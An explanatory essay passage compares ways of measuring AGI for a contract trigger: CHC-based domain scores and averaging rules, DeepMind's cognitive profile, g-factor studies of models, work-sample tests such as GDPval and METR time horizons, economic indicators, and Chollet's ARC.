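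Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists developed the theory by applying factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of scores that tend to rise and fall together, to about a century of test results. It has three tiers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests given individually now follow it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from the theory, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

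"A Definition of AGI" sets a test with ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI. The paper grades two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
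| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the conflict in a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
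| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5 improved most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but it still scored zero for storing new memories. It also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Evaluators can test for this by asking about an event that never happened, such as a campaign by Napoleon in South Africa.

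A model may be able to make up for poor memory by taking notes or rereading a long record of earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". In their view, using long records is inefficient, takes a lot of computation, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, while searching for facts is no substitute for remembering experience. Better tools could overturn the engineering part of this argument. The rest depends on the purpose of the test. A customer may not care how a system remembers last week's instructions, but the method matters when a test scores mental abilities separately.

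Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but leave the choice of test questions open, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date and makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. But different graders may issue different scores. In a contract dispute, OpenAI could report a score of 100 while Microsoft reported 90, and both could claim to have followed the instructions, so the clause would have to name a grader.

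The threshold is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything the test covers, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with this hypothetical person and do not report scores for a sample of real adults.

The score also doesn't measure what OpenAI's Charter describes. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the $100 billion profit test and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. That term is much closer to the Charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. If Microsoft and OpenAI had replaced the Charter's wording with this score, they would have made the trigger easier to measure but also changed its meaning.

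In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original figures. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5, so GPT-5's score of 57 is a poor guide to what the company's current systems can do.

### How to average the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems by taking the arithmetic mean of their scores in ten equally weighted domains. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets a system appear general while it fails completely at something essential.

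GPT-4's general knowledge subscores were 100% for common sense, science, social science and history, and 0% for culture. The arithmetic mean of the five is 80%.

The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. A single zero would make the product zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. Four perfect scores and one zero then give the fifth root of 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.000001, which is about 0.063, or 6 out of 100.

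The choice of average determines whether strengths can offset gaps. An arithmetic mean counts a point the same wherever the system earns it, so four perfect scores can make up for a zero. That suits a quiz team, which can lose one round and still win, better than it suits an interpreter who knows two languages perfectly but forgets each sentence before translating it. In a geometric mean, a score near zero pulls down the whole result however good the others are.

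Both averages belong to a family called generalised means. For scores s₁ to sₙ and any number p other than zero, the generalised mean is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the generalised mean is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence measure averages the generalised mean over all values of p from −1 to 1, so strengths can partly make up for weaknesses and the lowest score alone does not determine the result.

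| Rule | Scores of 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 80 | 27 | 58 |
| Halfway to geometric (p = 0.5) | 64 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence measure | 28 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati published the figures for the two models and used a total of 58 for GPT-5, but the current version of *A Definition of AGI* gives 57. A system that scored 57 in every domain would get 57 under every rule in the table, so GPT-5 loses points only because its abilities are uneven.

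The stricter rules are extremely sensitive to the difference between no ability and very little, a weakness that would matter a great deal in a contract. The floor of one millionth is a mathematical convenience, not a measurement. If Fourati had used a floor of 1% instead, the geometric mean in the five-score example would be 40, not 6. Similarly, if a grader gave GPT-5 one of the ten points for storing memories, its arithmetic total would rise from 57 to 58, but its geometric mean would rise from about 15 to 49 and its coherence score from 24 to 48.

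Fourati regards this sensitivity as a virtue and shows that both measures rise substantially if GPT-5's memory storage score improves from 0% to 30%. This helps a developer decide what to work on, but if two companies had billions of dollars at stake, their whole dispute would be about whether a system deserved one point in its worst domain.

The averaging method matters much less when no score is zero. Fourati also applied the coherence measure to the scores of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 17 ordinary benchmarks, all of which were at least 23%. The model's arithmetic mean was about 72, and its coherence score was 67.

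Fourati supports the coherence measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18%. GPT-5's 24 on the coherence measure is closer to that range than its 58 is. This is weak support, because two percentages can be similar without measuring the same thing. A better argument is that some abilities depend on others. For example, a system that cannot retain what it learned yesterday will have trouble with a month-long project, whatever its score in mathematics.

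The same choice arises inside each domain. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing because speech recognition and voice account for most of the points. If all five auditory skills counted equally, its score would be 33%, and with a geometric mean it would be close to zero, because GPT-5 failed three of them completely. A contract would need rules for combining skill scores into domain scores and domain scores into a total.

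Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism in their paper. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They also describe equal weighting as one of many reasonable choices. These are good answers for researchers, who can discuss the ten scores, but a contract needs a rule that turns those scores into a yes or a no.

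The definition does require a score of 100 in every domain, because AGI requires an average of 100 and no domain score can exceed 100. This is true for any of these averages, so the choice between them matters only if the parties set a lower threshold. They probably would, since otherwise one failed listening exercise could hold up a transfer of billions of dollars.

They could also set a minimum for each domain instead of averaging them. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes this for families of abilities such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and counts only a system's worst result across the sets of tests in each family. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) similarly ties labels such as "Baby AGI" to numerical conditions and would require publishing a key threshold before the audit period begins. Publishing thresholds early would help in a contract,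 since neither side could adjust the numbers after seeing the results. Counting only the worst result is riskier, because one badly designed test could block a finding of AGI.

### DeepMind's 2026 framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which replaces levels with a profile of cognitive abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties.

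DeepMind's list partly overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It omits speed, on which GPT-5 scored only 3 out of 10, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately. But DeepMind's list includes attention and metacognition, which are not domains in the CHC-based score. A system could therefore close every gap found with one framework and still have gaps under the other.

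Evaluation has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that the developer cannot train on them, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Evaluators then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, for each faculty, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile.

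The clearest gap in earlier proposals was the lack of a human sample. Burnell and colleagues say existing efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, "lack robust comparisons to human performance". Their comparison group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States.

This group differs from the skilled adults in DeepMind's 2023 framework, and the change could lower the bar considerably for specialised tasks. Suppose one adult in ten can read Spanish. A system that reads Spanish worse than all of those readers would fall short of Competent under the 2023 framework, but it could still outperform 90% of a representative sample of adults, because that 90% cannot read Spanish at all. The effect would be smaller for tasks that need no special training, such as following a conversation.

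The framework sets no threshold score for AGI. Burnell and colleagues instead describe three hypothetical profiles. A system below the human median in at least one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. The closest they come to a rule is that a system that lags behind people in any faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence.

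A clause could adopt one of these profiles as its trigger. The middle one requires above-median performance in every faculty, which is much more demanding than average human ability. Half of people are above the median in any one faculty, but far fewer are above it in all ten. If the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be. If they followed a normal distribution and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in 11, or 9%. A company that wanted AGI to arrive early could fairly complain that the clause held its system to a standard that most humans do not meet.

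Evaluators could not have run the whole assessment when DeepMind published it. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests, and many of the good tests were public. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for better tests of half of the faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

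### Whether human test structure carries over to machines

All these proposals borrow their categories from human psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared part of the scores the general factor, or g. Because of this shared factor, a few hours of testing can indicate how well a person will do at tasks the tests didn't include.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI models by treating them like people taking a set of tests. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58% of the scores were missing. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people.

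Some of that 90% arises because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. Comparing models released close together gave similar results. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as laboratories stopped relying on larger versions of the same design and began adding tools and step-by-step reasoning. After September 2024 the share was 64%, but this was for only four models on a smaller set of benchmarks.

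Krakauer also removed the general factor and examined what was left. Models with relatively good scores on PhD-level science questions tended to have relatively poor ones on school arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.80. Krakauer takes such results as evidence that more of one ability comes at the expense of another, but mostly negative correlations would be expected anyway. When five tests contribute almost equally to a shared factor, as these did, removing it forces the remainders to cancel out, so their average correlation has to be close to −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. Two pairs of tests were still positively correlated, competition mathematics with PhD-level science and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests two groups of related abilities beneath the general factor.

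Larger studies also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. A 2024 study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the figure at 65.6%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). These studies used different benchmarks, so their percentages don't form a trend, but all of them are above the human range. Even if the general factor has fallen from almost total, it remains strong, and Krakauer's own statistical checks could not confirm a second factor.

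Even if AI models' abilities shared a strong general factor, their profiles could still be jagged. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 in memory. The two sets of scores rise together and are perfectly correlated, but all three models have terrible memories. Factor analysis would miss this weakness because it compares models with each other, not with people, as an AGI clause does. A psychologist can use a person's mathematics score to estimate their memory because other people have taken both tests. Whether a model's memory has reached human level can't be inferred from its mathematics score and has to be tested separately.

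The general factor may also have different causes in machines. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) attributes it to patterns in the training data, the design of the models and quirks in how they process text, and claims that it has nothing in common with human g. The paper presents this as a theorem, but the formula only lists the proposed causes and doesn't rule out shared ones. As experimental evidence, the paper reports that eight models all got perfect scores on a 50-question test of acquired knowledge, and calculates that this would be almost impossible by chance. The simplest explanation is that the questions were too easy for the models. That would make the test a poor way to compare them, but it wouldn't prove that human tests can never work on machines.

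A better objection is that a question can measure one thing in a person and another in a machine. Someone who repeats 20 digits backwards has an unusually good working memory. A language model can look back at the digits in its input, so the same result shows little about its working memory. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that comparing families of models requires separate evidence that the questions measure the same thing in each family. It also reports that language models' rankings on human psychological tests did not predict their rankings on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings were reversed. Those are attitudes, so the reversals are only indirect evidence about tests of ability.

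Burnell and colleagues reply in part that their framework judges what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine need not have the same mental processes as a person. They accept that some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, that machines will have abilities not on the framework's list, and that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical work. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient for having an ability.

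These replies work well for ruling AGI out. If most adults can remember last week's conversation and a system cannot, it lacks something people have, whatever the statistical structure of its abilities. Showing that a system is AGI is harder, because it requires inferring thousands of untested abilities from a high score. Morris and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 about five challenges from Gary Marcus, including understanding a film and cooking in a stranger's kitchen. They argued that failing some of the challenges might show that a system is not AGI, but that it was unclear whether passing them all would show that it is.

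Researchers also disagree about whether to test systems with their tools. Krakauer compares testing a modern AI system without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they worry that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of internet search if the system can look up the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues think search can hide the weakness they want to find. If a contract clause used their score, the parties would have to decide beforehand whether a file of saved notes counts as long-term memory, because counting it could by itself give a system points in a domain where GPT-5 scored zero.

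## Testing AI on paid work

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test for AI. Machines would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers could track progress by the fraction of jobs that machines did acceptably. The AGI Society includes Nilsson's idea in its list of proposed tests of general intelligence. The employment test is much closer to the Charter's "economically valuable work" than a score for memory or reasoning, because it measures how a system performs at work directly.

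Testing a system on every occupation would take years, so researchers test it on samples of work. The main tests differ in where the tasks come from, which people the system is compared with, and what counts as success.

### Deliverables and whole projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's own sample of professional work. OpenAI started with nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and within each sector it chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average.

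For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled deliverables from the AI and the expert. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Grok's deliverables sometimes included its name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

GDPval's headline score counts ties in the AI's favour, so it measures how often a system at least matches a professional, but the Charter requires a system to outperform people. A system that tied every comparison would score 100% without outperforming anybody, so a clause that used this test would have to count wins separately from ties.

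*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested larger pieces of work. It used 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken people 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

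Mazeika and colleagues also recorded what each project cost, so they could weight the results by money, much as an evaluator could weight work by wages. The average project cost $633, but the median was $200. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but would have done at most 16% of the work by value.

Both sets of scores date from October 2025, and laboratories have since released much stronger models. The gap between the two sets is still useful because the teams published them in the same month.

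### Agent tests in 2026

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) is a broader test from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 industry experts helped assemble its 1,490 tasks, which cover 55 fields of mainly digital work. An agent works on a computer with the software a professional would use, and a program usually scores the result against an expert's reference version. Many tasks also have a condition that the agent must meet to score at all. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would cause a collision, however accurate they are otherwise.

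Automatic scoring is cheap and repeatable, but it limits which tasks a test can include. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because it has no correct answer. They prefer asking an agent to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the result with the original. But designers are paid partly to decide what to make, and reproducing a game doesn't test that.

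At launch, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored highest, passing 24.0% of the tasks. It passed 38% of the easiest group, 23% of the middle group and none of the 38 hardest. By September, OpenAI had reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the AGI Society.

That could be a very large advance or a moderate one, depending on which measure OpenAI used, which the AGI Society doesn't specify. Sun and colleagues report both the share of tasks that earn full marks and the average mark, which was about 42% for GPT-5.5 across the three groups. A score of 59.3% is about two and a half times the June result if it is the share of tasks that earn full marks, but about 17 points higher if it is the average mark.

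OpenAI also reported 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, another agent test. The AGI Society lists no human score beside either result, so it is hard to use them as evidence that Astra outperforms people. A score of 41.4% could be excellent or poor, depending on whether professionals would average 30% or 95% under the same rules.

In the most recent study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's general index of AI capability. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The result comes from one small organisation with unusual work, but the standard is close to Nilsson's, which is whether the employer would find the work acceptable.

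### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, the evaluation group that worked inside Anthropic, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. The system itself usually takes much less time than a person. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

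To find a horizon, METR first pays skilled programmers and security specialists to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. METR then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for METR's original curve:

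ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and α and β are the numbers that best fit the agent's results. A larger α means a more capable agent, and a larger β means its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, every doubling of a task's length cuts the odds by the same factor.

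At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the slope β determines by how much.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. With time in minutes, those two points give an α of about 4.0 and a β of about 0.56, which we can use to predict the success rate at other task lengths.

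| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. An employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 therefore can't get a reliable answer from this test.

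An agent with a 50% success rate can reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability came from particular tasks it could not do, which a customer could learn to avoid. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need. Under that model, the 80% horizon is about 32% of the 50% horizon, which for GPT-5 would be 44 minutes. The measured figure was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed more of the shorter tasks than a constant risk would predict, and METR's breakdown helps explain why.

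### When models outgrow the tasks

The fitted curve is reliable only if the test includes tasks that the system fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models. The following month it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

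Small choices in the analysis matter more when there are few hard tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

In November, METR published a new version of the test with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

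At that speed, a clause that required a 40-hour horizon would take effect only about nine months later at an 80% success rate than at 50%, even though GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. This estimate assumes that the ratio and the pace of progress both hold. Nine months of revenue sharing could still be worth billions of dollars to OpenAI or Microsoft.

The human times are uncertain too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR relied on an expert's figure for 29% of the tasks in its earlier set, because too few people had completed them or the measurements were invalid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a measured horizon of 40 hours could be anything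 from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a model has reached a particular horizon, which is what a contract would normally depend on.

It is also unclear whether the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian found that this time predicted AI success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but hardly at all among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. They cite other research in which it was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work, so no single number could represent them all.

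### Why the tests disagree about the same model

GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, but passed only 24% of Agents' Last Exam. The scores of 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index are proportionally further apart, although they come from different systems. Some of the difference comes from the kinds of work tested. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by their total pay, while Mazeika and colleagues sampled freelance work for the Remote Labor Index, which includes a lot of design, audio and video, so a low score on freelance projects doesn't prove that a system would do badly at the average office job.

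Task size also matters, because a whole project usually contains many smaller tasks and one serious mistake can spoil it. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of ten necessary steps and can't repair its mistakes, it finishes the project about 35% of the time. An agent that can correct its own mistakes will do much better, so a test of separate steps is a poor guide to performance on the whole project.

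Most tests also give the system clearer instructions than a new employee would get. The GDPval tasks include all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when some of it was removed. GDPval also excludes work that depends on proprietary software, private information or talking to other people. METR's tasks are self-contained too, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

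The gap may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may arise because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general capability index.

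Finally, the tests differ in how they score unfinished or flawed work. On the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 averaged 65% but earned full marks on only 38% of tasks. Partial credit can overstate how useful the work is to a client, who can't file an incomplete tax return. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists and found that work could satisfy the items and still fall below a professional standard, especially in design. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

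The November version of METR's test included work that depends on such judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of METR's paid work, so the models' failure at it is direct evidence about one job, though a rare one.

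### Evidence from the economy

Workplace data avoid many of these problems because real customers give vague instructions and reject bad work. Programmers have used AI more heavily than most workers, and two studies from 2026 measured how their output changed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

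According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the second study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Both increases can be real. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a piece of software, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. If planning, review and testing take as long as before, releases rise by 30%. An evaluator who counted code would see a far larger effect than one who counted releases, and one who counted downloads might see very little. The Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" doesn't specify which measure is right, although unreleased code has no value to users.

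Employment data cover more occupations, but the cause of any change is harder to establish. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

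The report names AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic are also plausible, and a trend from before 2020 may not predict 2026 well. Even if AI caused the whole gap, 1.5 million is only about 1% of US jobs, far from "most". But employment could also understate what AI is doing, because a company can keep its staff and have them supervise AI that does most of the work.

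Nadella's test instead covers the whole economy, requiring 10% annual growth in world output. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that he dismissed claims of AGI as benchmark hacking, and it calls 10% growth improbable. At that rate, the world economy would double in just over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

Growth on that scale would be hard to fake because neither party to a contract controls world output, and public agencies publish the figures. But the figures alone can't be used to determine whose system caused the growth, so an advance by Anthropic or Google could trigger a clause about OpenAI's technology. A rapid recovery from a recession could also raise growth for a year without AI.

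Economic evidence also arrives late. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to reorganise and governments had to change their rules. A clause that required such evidence could leave OpenAI sharing a technology for years after the technology had met the Charter's test of ability.

Sun and colleagues explain the weak economic effects so far differently. They think the problem is largely evaluation, because popular benchmarks don't measure sustained performance on valuable work. If they are right, modest growth is a sign that the systems are less capable than their scores suggest, whereas the systems may be as capable as they appear if slow adoption is the main reason. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results fit both explanations, since the same delay would occur whether an agent can't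 plan and review a release or a company hasn't yet reorganised its reviews.

### Which meaning of the Charter each result supports

A good result of each kind could support a different interpretation of "most economically valuable work".

| Result | Interpretation it could support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of GDPval comparisons won outright | Better quality on most computer-based tasks in high-paying occupations | A person has already specified each task, so it is weak evidence of autonomy |
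| Most Remote Labor Index projects accepted | Completing most freelance projects without help, by number or by price | Matching the freelancer is enough to pass |
| A time horizon of several weeks at 80% | High autonomy on long software tasks | Little evidence about other occupations |
| Most of Agents' Last Exam passed | Ability across a wide range of digital work | No score for a sample of professionals |
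| AI replaces people in most jobs | Outperforming people in actual use | Law, price and adoption affect the date |
| World growth of 10% a year | A very large economic effect | Can't be tied to one system |

For a contract that covers only computer-based work, the strongest combination would be outright wins on GDPval, as evidence of better quality, and accepted freelance projects, which would show that the system can deliver a whole piece of work. To find out whether a system can hold a job, the parties would still need a trial like Epoch's, but one that lasts months and covers many employers.

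None of these tests is enough if the Charter's "work" includes physical work. Patwardhan, Mazeika, Sun and their colleagues all left it out, and METR's tasks are mostly about software.

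## Testing how fast AI learns unfamiliar tasks

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's tasks measure what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that existing skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can raise a system's skill at almost any known task with more training data or more built-in knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

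ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop created to run tests based on this idea, rejects definitions of AGI like the one in OpenAI's Charter. It considers automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence".

### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet's formula averages a system's results over a range of tasks. Without some of the detail, the result for each task is

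value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system has before it encounters the task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test requires beyond what the system has practised, and is zero if practice alone supplies the answers.

Suppose two systems learn to fill in a new customs form equally well. Both start with 80 units of relevant knowledge, and each practice form adds one unit of experience. The first system needs 20 forms and the second needs 20,000, so the denominator, knowledge plus experience, is 100 for the first and 20,080 for the second. If everything else were equal, the first system would score about 200 times as high. The real gap would be wider, because less of the test is new to a system that has practised on 20,000 forms.

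A system that passed every job test through prior training would score badly on Chollet's measure, because that training would make the fraction's denominator very large and bring the generalisation difficulty in its numerator close to zero. The system could meet the Charter's definition of AGI and still have almost no intelligence in Chollet's sense.

An employer might not care how quickly an AI learns. Chollet accepts that testing skill alone is appropriate when the aim is to get a known task done, and a company licensing a model mostly wants to know what it can do. Learning matters more if the contract lasts for years, because jobs change and a system that can't pick up new work will become less useful. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, also questions defining intelligence as efficient learning. The speaker accepts that efficient learning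 is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it measures knowledge and difficulty by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, and there is no general method for finding those programs. Chollet therefore proposed a practical test in the same paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1.

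### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry, and every task is different, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

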